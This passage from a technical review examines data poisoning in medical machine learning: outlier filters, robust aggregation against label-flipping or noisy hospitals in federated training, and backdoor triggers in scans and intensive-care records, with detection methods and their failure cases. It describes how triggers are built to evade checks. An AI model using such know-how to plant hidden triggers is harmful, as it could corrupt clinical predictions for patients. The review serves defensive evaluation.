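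Covering rare diseases takes more verification time. If a disease appears in one record in 1,000, a random sample needs about 4,740 records for a 95% chance of including at least two cases. Verifying that many records at five minutes each would take nearly 400 hours. Selecting records by their recorded diagnosis is much faster. Verifying two examples of each of 200 diagnoses would take about 33 hours, but this works only for diseases with their own label. If the labels are just "tumour" and "no tumour", a trusted set balanced between them may contain no example of a rare tumour.

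SAGE's results suggest that gaps in the trusted set would cause more clean images to be wrongly removed. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, the number of clean images lost rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. (Their main results imply a loss of 350 to 500 for the balanced set, still far lower than with random selection.) Images from patients with a disease missing from the trusted set could be among those lost.

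### Which patients the filters remove

Outlier filters flag rare data, so they are likely to flag people from small groups. *FairOD* (2020) argues this about outlier detection in general and shows that a minority group's outlier scores rise as the difference in group sizes grows.

Software that looks for wrong labels can also confuse mislabeled images with hard cases. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), which deals with medical images, explains that a model can be very uncertain about either kind. The paper's method tries to separate the two by tracking how the uncertainty changes during training.

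In a benchmark of such detectors, *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), examples from rare classes often received lower trust scores than those from common ones. Filtering each class separately, for example by keeping the most trusted half of each, prevents a rare diagnosis from disappearing altogether, but it wouldn't protect patient E, who is a rare case within a common diagnosis.

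The clinical evidence mostly concerns simpler rules. *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network* describes a study of adult weight that treated heights below 4 feet as implausible. The study excluded 6,954 of about 6.26 million people (0.11%) because they had no plausible height, weight or body mass index. Most of the implausible values were probably errors, but some adults with dwarfism are shorter than 4 feet.

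A filter can also remove a single value and keep the rest of the patient's record. *Identification and Prediction of Clinical Phenotypes in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* treated extreme laboratory results as missing, using a cut-off based on three times the range of the middle half of the values. Very high markers of inflammation can be a sign of severe COVID-19, so this rule could remove some of the most informative results.

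Rules that require complete records affect far more people. Subedar and colleagues tested one that removed intensive-care patients if at least 10% of their hourly vital signs were missing or zero. Gaps can occur when a patient leaves for a scan or an operation, so they are probably related to how ill the patient is. The rule shifted the average of almost every vital sign, in different directions for patients who died and those who survived. The model was therefore learning from a different kind of patient, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this made deaths easier or harder to predict.

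*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* links rules that require sufficient patient data with racial and ethnic bias. But these rules don't always exclude disadvantaged patients disproportionately. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, one such rule kept 181,036 of 454,612 young adults in New York. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covered 23.2% of those who met the rule and 21.6% of those who did not.

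None of this directly measures how the four outlier scores affect minority patients, but a hospital could measure it on its own data. *Picket* (2020) compares the share of clean records that a filter keeps in each group. In two non-medical datasets, the shares kept by Picket's filter differed by less than 5 percentage points for most of the characteristics tested. The comparison requires knowing which records are clean, so a hospital would need a trusted set with enough people from each group.

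A hospital can also have an expert check flagged records instead of deleting them. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) describes a way to do this on a fixed budget. Software sets aside the samples that seem clean, then chooses a batch of the others whose correction should help the model most. An expert relabels the batch, the developer retrains the model, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. The expert could correct patient C's label, and keep patient E's after finding the blood disorder in the hospital's notes.

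## Hospitals with flipped labels in federated image training

In federated learning, records cannot be opened at the server, so an expert cannot recheck suspicious ones there. Robust aggregation needs only the model updates that hospitals send. Researchers have tested it on networks of simulated hospitals in which some sites flip labels and others send meaningless numbers.

### Four ways to combine updates

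Suppose five hospitals with equal weights train a shared model, and their updates for one parameter are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −8. The plain average is −0.76, so the server would lower the parameter even though four of the five updates would raise it.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the five values and takes the middle one, which is 1.0 here. It would get the same result if the last hospital had sent −8,000. The middle value may come from a different hospital for each parameter, so the combined update usually differs from every update the hospitals sent.

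The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it as the average of the values left after the server removes a fraction β from each end. (In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything at all.) With β at 0.2, the server removes −8 and 1.2, and the other three values average 1.0.

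The developer has to choose β in advance. If two hospitals sent −8 and the others sent 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the same setting would remove only one of the harmful values, and the result would be −1.97. The median would still be 1.0.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives a mathematical limit on the error with the trimmed mean. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the share of dishonest participants, m is the number of participants and n is the number of samples each one has. The harm from a given share of dishonest participants therefore halves when everyone has four times as much data. The limit for the median has an extra term of 1/n but rests on weaker assumptions.

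Krum selects one hospital's whole update instead of blending several. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it in the same paper in which they proved that a single participant can control a weighted average. With n hospitals, of which the developer expects at most f to be malicious, it works as follows:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it, measuring distance across all the parameters at once.
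2. It squares these distances and adds them up to get the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest for that round.

With five hospitals and f = 1, each update is scored against its two nearest neighbours. The score is 0.02 for the updates 1.0 and 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, and about 160 for −8. The server uses 1.0 or 1.1.

Krum guards against collusion by comparing each update only with its nearest neighbours. Suppose five honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A malicious hospital sends 50, and its partner sends 9.25, the average of the other six values. If the server compared each update with all the others, 9.25 would have the lowest score and be selected, because the 50 pulls the average up to 9.25. With f = 2, Krum compares each update with only its three nearest neighbours. The three nearest to 9.25 are all about 8 away, so its score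 is higher than those of the honest updates and Krum does not select it.

Krum assumes that there are at least 2f + 3 participants, where f is the number of malicious ones, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). With ten hospitals, this assumption holds only if at most three are malicious.

The fourth method, Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS), comes from Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022), in *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*. It keeps every hospital's model but gives suspicious ones very little weight, and nobody has to estimate how many hospitals are malicious. In each round, the server does the following:

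1. It measures the straight-line distance between every pair of models, and also their cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them.
2. It makes one table for each kind of distance, with a row for each hospital.
3. It runs COPOD, a standard outlier detector, on each table. COPOD scores a row by how extreme its entries are, and the server averages each hospital's two scores to get rᵢ.
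4. It turns the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the models.

The weight of hospital i is

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ)

The two distances detect different faults. Multiplying a model by 100 moves it far from the others without changing its direction, while reversing it gives it an obviously wrong angle. With invented scores of 1 for each of the four honest hospitals in the first example and 6 for the hospital that sent −8, the weights are about 25% for each honest hospital and 0.2% for the fifth, which gives a combined value of 1.03.

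### Ten simulated hospitals with chest X-rays

Alkhunaizi and colleagues' main experiment used 191,456 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, labelled for 13 findings. They divided the images equally among ten simulated hospitals, each with a similar mix, and trained for 100 rounds.

The table gives the AUC on test images, averaged over the 13 findings and over all rounds. "Noise" means that a hospital sent random numbers, and "scaled" means that it multiplied its parameters before sending them.

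| Rule | No attack | One site flips labels | Two flip labels, two send noise | Four send noise | Four send noise or scaled parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DOS | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

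In all three attacks that involved noise, plain averaging left the model no better than guessing, while DOS kept the AUC at 0.67 or above. Flipped labels alone did far less damage, with one label-flipping hospital lowering the AUC from 0.70 to 0.69 under plain averaging. No defence improved on that, so the study gives no evidence that robust aggregation helps against a single hospital with flipped labels.

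An average over 13 findings can hide a large drop in one of them, though. If the whole 0.01 drop in the average came from one finding, its AUC fell by about 0.13. Alkhunaizi and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping harms the class it targets, but they report only the averages. They also don't make clear whether the hospital, in changing "class label 0 to 1", swapped one finding for another or marked an absent finding as present.

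A β too low to remove four values from the same end would explain why the trimmed mean collapsed under noise from four hospitals, but the paper doesn't report the value of β.

The median withstood noise but not the scaled parameters. With ten hospitals, the median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values. If four malicious values are all too low, the fifth and sixth are the two lowest honest values. Their midpoint is still plausible, but using a value from the low end of the honest range round after round could push the model in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the median's performance began to decline at about round 60.

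Krum's results are hard to interpret. Four of the ten hospitals were malicious, one more than Krum's guarantee allows. Alkhunaizi and colleagues also describe Krum as scoring each update by its distance from the average of all updates, which is not the original rule. Under their description, Krum would select the update from the colluding hospital that sent 9.25, because 9.25 is exactly the average. If they tested that version, their figures are not a fair test of Krum.

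They also tried an attack that another research group had designed to defeat Krum. The AUC was 0.50 with Krum and 0.65 with DOS, but this comparison favours DOS because nobody had designed an attack to defeat it. *DISBELIEVE* (2023) later found that distance-based rules can fail on medical images when harmful updates stay close to honest ones.

### The same defence with skin lesions

Real hospitals differ from one another more than the ten in the chest X-ray test, so Alkhunaizi and colleagues also used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs in seven categories. They gave each simulated hospital a different mix of lesions. In one attack, three hospitals sent noise. In another, two sent noise, one multiplied its parameters by 100, and one multiplied its own by −0.5.

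With 10% to 50% of the hospitals malicious, the AUC with DOS was between 0.695 and 0.711, compared with 0.70 without an attack. At 60% it fell to 0.554, as expected once the honest hospitals are a minority. The model scored slightly higher with 40% malicious hospitals than with none, so differences of 0.01 in these experiments, including the drop from 0.70 to 0.69 on the chest X-rays, may well be due to chance.

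No malicious hospital flipped labels in the two skin-lesion attacks. The study also gives results only for DOS on this collection, so it is unclear whether the plain median would have done as well, or whether DOS reduced the influence of honest hospitals with an unusual mix of lesions.

### Label flipping on its own

In *Histopathological Image Classification and Vulnerability Analysis using Federated Learning*, Vyas, Patra and Shukla (2023) tested label flipping without noise. Despite the title, they too used the skin photographs in HAM10000, not tissue slides. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model by federated averaging for 100 rounds, and one of them replaced between 2% and 20% of its labels with random wrong ones.

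Accuracy was 67.10% without the attack. It was lowest, at 66.05%, when the hospital had changed 16% of its labels, a difference of 21 more errors on 2,003 test images. With 20% changed, accuracy was 67.25%, slightly higher than without the attack.

The model was too weak for this result to mean much. The most common type of lesion made up 1,327 of the test images, so a program that always chose it would have been right 66.25% of the time. Even with clean labels, the model recognised no cases of three of the seven types, perhaps because the researchers had shrunk every photograph to 28 by 28 grey pixels.

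When the hospital changed 14% of its labels, overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but the share of cases that the model recognised fell from 8% to zero for one type (228 test images) and from 7% to 3% for another (222 test images). If the hospitals were of equal size, just 1.4% of all the training labels were false. However, the study gives only one result for each setting, and results might differ this much between training runs even with clean labels.

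A far larger share of false labels does clear harm. In *Towards More Robust Federated Learning with Medical Imaging Model Anomaly Detection* (2024), Korobeinikov, Chuprov and Reznik divided 4,708 chest X-rays among ten simulated hospitals. Two hospitals swapped the labels "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" on all their images, which made about 20% of all labels false. With plain averaging, the model's average loss rose slowly during training instead of falling.

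The defence groups the hospitals' models into clusters and measures how far each model is from the centre of the main cluster. It converts this distance into a trust score that also depends on earlier rounds, and permanently excludes any hospital whose score falls below a threshold. In every simulation it found both malicious hospitals, and the average loss dropped as soon as they were excluded.

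Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the average seems to include the malicious hospitals until they were excluded, and even a perfect model has a high loss on swapped labels. A longer test avoids this problem by measuring accuracy only at the honest hospitals. Their accuracy was lower and less steady when the malicious hospitals stayed until round 500 than when they left at round 10, so the swapped labels did damage the shared model.

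Each of the ten hospitals had a random portion of the same collection. The experiment therefore can't show whether the defence would also exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients, which would be a serious mistake if the exclusion is permanent.

### When the outlier is honest

This example reuses the five updates but replaces −8 with an honest 3.0 from a hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere, such as a cancer centre. The DOS figures again use the invented scores.

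| Rule | Result with −8 | Result with 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.76 | 1.44 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| DOS | 1.03 | 1.05 |

The defences reduce the cancer centre's influence almost as much as they reduced the attacker's. The median and the trimmed mean would still be 1.1 if the centre had sent 1.2 or 300.

Replacing the average with the median or trimmed mean does the most harm for rare diseases. Suppose nine of ten hospitals have never treated a certain tumour, and their updates are 0 for a parameter that helps to recognise it. The tenth hospital sends 5. The average is 0.5, so the model gradually learns about the tumour, but the median and the trimmed mean are 0 in every round, so a model trained with either one never learns about it.

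Large hospitals can also lose influence, because the basic versions of these rules count every site equally. In the earlier three-site example, the site with 8,000 of the 10,000 patients sent −2 and the other two sent 1, so the weighted average was −1.40, while the median is 1. Using the median helps if the large site's labels are wrong, but if they are right, the server has discarded the evidence from 80% of the patients.

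How much this lowers accuracy depends on the rule. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared several rules on everyday photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it uses one participant's update in each round and no single participant had a representative set of photographs. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

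When sites differ enough, plain averaging can protect against flipped labels better than aggregation methods designed to resist attacks. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* with ten participants, one of which flipped all its labels. They used handwritten digits and everyday photographs, not medical images.

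When participants had similar data, most of the robust rules did well, and with the simplest model they clearly beat plain averaging. When the data differed moderately, the results were mixed. When each participant had images of only one class, plain averaging did best and the trimmed mean did very badly. No rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack, but in that last test the malicious participant had all the images of its class, so no way of combining updates could have replaced those images.

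Peng and colleagues' explanation is that flipping labels can do only limited damage to an update. The malicious site still follows the normal training procedure, so it can't send −8,000. Let A be the greatest distance between a label-flipping site's update and the honest average, and ξ the greatest distance between any honest site's update and that average. If δ is the share of sites with flipped labels, the error that remains after long training is, ignoring constants, at most

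plain averaging: δ²A²

trimmed mean: δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)²

If the honest sites are alike, ξ is small and the trimmed mean's limit is the lower of the two. If they differ greatly, ξ is about as large as A and the trimmed mean's limit is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of sites have flipped labels and 25 when 40% do.

The test that most favoured averaging was more extreme than any hospital network, because no real hospital sees only one diagnosis. The proof also covers only sites that train normally on wrong labels. The limit A doesn't apply to a site that sends noise or scaled parameters, which is why plain averaging could do well here and fail completely in the chest X-ray experiment.

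### How realistic the attacks are

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning federated learning exaggerates the danger. Some published attacks assume that the attacker controls 25% of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for the share of participants with false data, and 0.01% for the share that send falsified updates.

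Within those limits, attacks on phone networks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point when the server used a robust rule. Norm bounding, a very simple rule that shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a set limit, was enough. With a limit of 1.5 in the five-hospital example, −8 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.54, which is too low but positive.

They also consider networks of up to 100 organisations, such as banks and hospitals. They think falsified updates are unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. False data had no effect in their simulations of such networks, even with plain averaging.

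The argument about falsified updates is fairly convincing for hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues describe insiders who can alter data but not the training software. These insiders could flip labels, which was the mildest attack in the chest X-ray experiment, but could not send noise or scaled parameters. A software fault or failed transmission could still produce a meaningless update, so a hospital network has good reason to check the size of every update.

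The argument about false data is weaker. In the simulations, the false data came from a small share of individual customers or patients, and many honest organisations diluted it. A network of ten hospitals would dilute it much less. One compromised hospital is 10% of the participants, which is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Its staff don't need to break into anything to supply false data, and a contract with the hospital does little to stop an employee who is willing to break the rules.

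The March 2026 study by Chen and colleagues found that idealised tests often overstate the risk of data poisoning. Part of its argument depends on devices being selected at random in each round, which doesn't apply to hospitals that join every round.

The published results also cover only backdoors. Chen and colleagues' software can simulate label flipping, but they left those results out as incomplete. The study therefore doesn't show how dangerous a label-flipping hospital is.

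The advice on testing from Chen and colleagues does apply to hospitals. They recommend averaging results over the last tenth of the training rounds instead of reporting one final figure, and repeating tests on different kinds of data with realistic differences between participants. The results of Vyas and colleagues show how a single test can mislead. Testing only 16% flipped labels would have suggested that the attack works, while testing only 20% would have suggested that it improves the model.

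Most federated platforms leave defences against poisoning to the developer. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower have a built-in defence, and all three include Krum. Developers can add their own rules, as Korobeinikov and colleagues did with Flower, and some ledger-based systems also have a built-in defence.

Seven of the 14 platforms support secure aggregation, a form of encryption that protects privacy by letting the server calculate the sum of the updates without access to the individual updates. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and DOS all need the individual updates, so their ordinary forms don't work with secure aggregation. IBM FL and Flower offer both secure aggregation and Krum, but a hospital network that uses either platform may have to choose between the two features.

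## Hidden triggers in health records and scans

Sites that send noise or flip many labels make a model worse at ordinary cases, so a hospital that tests the model might notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary test cases don't contain its trigger.

### Clean accuracy and attack success

To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds the trigger to some training samples and gives them all the same false label, called the target. Suppose the attacker adds a small mark to brain scans that show tumours and labels them "no tumour". In a simplified model, the score for "no tumour" is

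score = e + w · t

where e is the evidence from the tissue, t is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is absent, and w is the weight the model gives to the mark. The poisoned scans push w up during training, because a high w makes the model's answers match their false labels. The honest scans don't push it down again, because t is 0 for all of them. For the same reason, a high w changes nothing when the model reads an ordinary scan. A real network must also learn to recognise the mark, which can disturb e a little.

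Researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary cases that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of cases with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, excluding cases that truly belong to that class.

The table combines two sets of tests with pooled data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) used small chest X-rays, with "normal" as the target. *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing* (Coduri, 2025), a master's thesis, used brain MRI scans, with "no tumour" as the target.

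| Images and model | Share poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, small network | 1% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| Chest X-rays, small network | 5% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| Brain MRI, MobileNetV2 | 10% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Brain MRI, VGG-16 | 10% | 98.0% | 80.2% | 99.9% |

A developer who measured only clean accuracy would probably suspect nothing in the first three rows. VGG-16 lost almost 18 percentage points, which Coduri attributes partly to a training setting that was too high for that network. The brain scans come from the Nickparvar collection, where near-copies and other shortcuts make it easy to reach high clean accuracy.

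Leaving out cases that already belong to the target class can greatly lower an attack's measured success rate. Another of Coduri's models classified 682 of 1,311 scans with the trigger (52%) as "no tumour". But 405 of the patients had no tumour, and among the others the attack succeeded in only 30.7% of cases.

### A trigger in intensive-care records

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. The models use data from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay, and a hospital could use their predictions to decide whom to treat first. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database, and covered 21,139 patients with 17 measurements each, such as temperature, weight and oxygen saturation.

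The researchers poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training records and trained three kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network designed for sequences. They designed the trigger without using knowledge of the models. The attack could make a model predict death for patients who survived, or the reverse. With 5% of the records poisoned and the strongest trigger they tried, it succeeded in 97% of cases on average. The AUC on ordinary patients stayed about the same.

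A trigger that added random noise to every measurement would be easy to find, because an adult's height would change from hour to hour. The researchers' trigger kept steady measurements steady and altered the others only in ways that they normally vary. Blood pressure rises and falls during a stay, so a slightly different series of readings looks like an ordinary patient's. About 57% of the values in the table were missing, and the trigger did not change which ones. It would therefore pass a range check or a check for odd patterns of missing data.

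Joe and colleagues judged how natural the records looked by plotting them and measuring the size of the changes. They did not test an outlier filter or ask clinicians to look for the false records. Their trigger altered each measurement separately, so checking the measurements against one another might reveal it, for instance by finding a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic.

The false outcomes are probably the attack's weakest point. Every poisoned record listed a survivor as dead or a dead patient as a survivor. A hospital can check deaths against its discharge records or a death register, which is much easier than verifying a diagnosis from an X-ray. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also alter a later patient's measurements, which requires access to the live record or to a monitoring device.

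### Five simulated sites and a vision-language model

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in federated learning with CLIP, a vision-language model that had already learned to link images to text from 400 million pairs. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers froze the encoder so that training could not change it, and trained only the final part of the model, which turns those numbers into an answer.

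Most of the paper is about evasion attacks, which alter new images after training. Its two defences also work when the model is in use, and the researchers tested them only against evasion. Those results don't show how well a poisoned training set can plant a backdoor, or how to remove one.

The backdoor test used five simulated sites, each with images mostly of one class. The images came from three public collections of small images, showing bowel tissue, organs in CT scans, and kidney cells. The test covered federated averaging and three variants. FedProx keeps each site's model close to the shared one, FedBN lets each site adjust for the brightness and contrast of its own data, and FedPer lets each site keep its own version of the model's final part.

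The table shows some of the results. Ranges cover three attack strengths.

| Method | Images | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | CT organs | 90.12% | 33.24% | 70.78% |
| Federated averaging | Bowel tissue | 84.74% | 18.69% | 99.93% |
| Federated averaging | Kidney cells | 58.96% | 32.07% | 100% |
| FedProx | Kidney cells | 45.99% | 43.48–44.96% | 99.84–99.98% |
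| FedBN | Kidney cells | 41.70% | 41.15–41.93% | 96.96–99.65% |
| FedPer | CT organs | 40.84% | 32.68–40.62% | 0% |
| FedPer | Kidney cells | 45.96% | 32.07% | 100% |

The backdoor attacks had success rates of 99.93% and 100% under federated averaging, but they were not hidden. Any routine test would reveal the drop in clean accuracy on bowel tissue from 84.74% to 18.69%.

The models may have given almost every image the same label. A model that always predicts the target label has an attack success rate of 100%, whether or not the trigger is there. On kidney cells, federated averaging and FedPer had the same clean accuracy, 32.07%, at every attack strength. That would happen if both always predicted a cell type that makes up 32.07% of the test images. Some of Coduri's models did fail this way. They labelled every scan "no tumour", which gave an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy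 of 30.9%, the share of patients without a tumour.

The FedProx and FedBN models for kidney cells are better examples of a hidden backdoor, because the attack almost always worked while accuracy on clean data hardly changed. But both models were wrong more than half the time even without an attack, so no hospital would have used them.

FedPer's 0% on CT organs is weak evidence that it defends against poisoning. The encoder was frozen and each site kept its own final part, so the sites shared nothing they had trained and a poisoned update could not spread. The sites also learned nothing from one another, which probably explains why FedPer reached only 40.84% without an attack, compared with 90.12% for federated averaging.

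Fime and colleagues don't report how many of the five sites were malicious or what share of the images they poisoned. Their results therefore can't show whether one dishonest hospital would be enough.

### Small images and frozen encoders

The standard images in these collections measure 28 by 28 pixels. Fime and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224, which adds no detail. A hospital X-ray can measure more than 2,000 pixels on each side.

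In Tamang's tests, the trigger covered about 1% of each chest X-ray. A radiologist would easily see a mark covering 1% of a full-size X-ray, while one only a few pixels wide might disappear when software shrinks the image for training. Shrinking also removes fine signs of disease, which makes it harder for the model to diagnose correctly. The attack success rate in a hospital could therefore be higher or lower than in these tests.

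Freezing a model's encoder makes a backdoor harder to plant, because the frozen layers can't learn to recognise the trigger. When Coduri froze the encoders, attack success fell from 98.9% to 30.7% for MobileNetV2 and from 99.9% to 9.3% for VGG-16. Freezing also lowered clean accuracy before any attack, from 99.2% to 81.4% for MobileNetV2 and from 98.0% to 94.5% for VGG-16. With much more poisoned data, the frozen models did learn the trigger, but they became worse at recognising tumours.

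This may explain the collapse that Fime and colleagues saw under federated averaging. It also suggests that a backdoor could be better hidden than theirs if a hospital network trains the whole model.

Coduri tested that case with four simulated sites that had similar data. When two or more were malicious, attack success was at least 92.8%. When only one was, success was "far from perfect", even though that site had poisoned 342 to 1,026 images (7.5% to 22.5% of the total). In pooled training, 571 poisoned images had been enough for near-total success, so the result depended on more than the number of poisoned images, and averaging with three honest sites gave some protection.

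Freezing the encoder helps only if it does not already contain a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a company that sells pretrained medical models, in which every customer receives the same backdoor. A hospital that froze an encoder from that company would preserve the backdoor.

### Grouping samples by the model's internal features

A model with a backdoor labels clean scans "no tumour" because of the tissue they show, but it gives poisoned scans the same label because of the trigger. Its internal numbers, called activations, often differ between the two groups. Outlier filters that use only the original data can't detect this difference.

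Activation clustering splits the training samples for each label into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group. The related spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a label's activations vary most, then scores each sample by its distance from the average in that direction.

On the chest X-rays, Tamang found that clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms when the data were clean. Spectral signatures did less well, and their AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.894 as the share of poisoned images rose from 1% to 10%. On this evidence, clustering would be a better choice than spectral signatures, which Abtahi and colleagues recommend as part of the main defence for medical images.

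Clustering and spectral signatures both failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs, when 10% of the images were poisoned. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, but clustering flagged nothing and spectral signatures did barely better than guessing. Tamang offers a likely explanation for the failure of clustering but none for the failure of spectral signatures.

Clustering always produces two groups, even in clean data, so the software ignores the smaller group if it contains more than 35% of the samples with that label. If the target label originally covers a share q of the dataset and the attacker moves a share p into it, the poisoned fraction of that label is

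p / (q + p)

For the X-rays this was 0.10 / (0.258 + 0.10), or about 28%, which is below the cut-off. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, which is above it.

The formula implies that the check can fail for rare diagnoses. If a disease makes up 2% of the images and an attacker adds false cases equal to 5% of the total, about 71% of the images with that label are poisoned. The software would then flag the genuine cases, because they are the smaller group. However, an attacker who wants the model to miss disease would choose "normal" as the target label, which is usually common enough for the check to work.

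Other attacks have defeated these methods. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite an experiment in which both failed against a backdoor planted by changing only the labels. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports that every defence it evaluated failed in some cases when a collection of non-medical images contained several backdoors at once.

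Clustering and spectral signatures need the training images as well as the model, and a federated server has only the model. Each hospital could run these checks on its own images. That might catch an insider who poisoned data at an honest hospital, but a dishonest hospital could skip the checks or falsely report that it found nothing.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a model without using the poisoned samples. For each answer the model can give, the software searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for images that belong to other classes. If one answer needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change may be the trigger.

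A server can run this search on the shared model, but it needs some ordinary images to test the changes on. Public images could work if they resemble the hospitals' own. The search would probably do poorly on a trigger like the one Joe and colleagues used, which spread slight changes over many measurements. Neither Tamang nor Coduri tested Neural Cleanse on their medical images.

Coduri instead used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. For the poisoned model, it highlighted medically relevant areas on ordinary brain scans and the mark on scans with the trigger. A doctor who saw the mark highlighted would have good reason to distrust the answer. But the method reveals a backdoor only when someone examines an image with the trigger, and in a federation those images are at the hospitals, not on the server. Coduri's examples are individual scans,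 so they don't show how often a doctor would catch the attack.

### Comparing independently trained models

A backdoor in one model is unlikely to be in another that learned from different data. Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which would run several models on each case and look for unusual patterns of disagreement. The models would differ in design, vendor and data source. MEDLEY still needs testing in practice, according to both their analysis and *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, which describes the system.

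Backdoors are hard to detect with this approach. Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, and they want the system to look for changes in the overall pattern of disagreements so that doctors don't have to investigate each one. If two models normally disagree on 400 of 10,000 scans and an attacker's trigger makes them disagree on 10 more, the increase looks like chance. Reviewing every disagreement could catch those 10 scans, but doctors would have to review all 410.

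A federated server usually has no independent model for comparison, because all the hospitals contribute to the same one. It could train two models, each with half of the hospitals, so that one malicious site could affect only one of them. Each model would then learn from fewer patients, which partly defeats the purpose of federating for a rare disease. Comparing the current model with an older version helps only if the older one has not been poisoned.

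### Testing accuracy by patient group

Kulkarni and colleagues studied an attack that adds no trigger and instead targets patients by age or sex. In a dataset of 26,684 chest X-rays, they changed "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" for one group at a time. The model trained on the altered labels missed more pneumonia in that group, but its overall performance did not change significantly.

When the researchers flipped 75% of the pneumonia labels for women, the AUC for women did not change significantly, but the share of pneumonia cases that the model missed rose. AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. If every woman's score drops by the same amount, their order stays the same, but more of them fall below the cut-off for a diagnosis.

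Comparing a group's results with the overall average can also miss the attack. With half of the pneumonia labels flipped for patients under 20, the share of cases the model missed was still about 4 percentage points lower in that group than overall. With 75% flipped, it was about 5 points higher. A hospital would do better to compare each group's results with those from an earlier model it trusts.

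Test data must include enough patients from each group that poisoning may harm. The main test set had only 50 X-rays from people over 80, too few for a reliable result. Two outside collections contained no children, so testing on those collections did not reveal the harm to the youngest group.

Testing by group can help reveal a backdoor if the trigger, such as a particular type of implant, occurs naturally in the data and is more common in one group.

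A federated server may not have the patients' ages and sexes or enough test cases from each group. The hospitals could send it counts of missed and detected cases by group, and the totals would cover many more people over 80 than any one hospital's counts. But a dishonest hospital could send false counts, as with the local scores in the tumour study.

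## False medical text in language model training

A language model learns from more text than any group of hospitals could check. Developers usually train one in two stages, and false text can enter at either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

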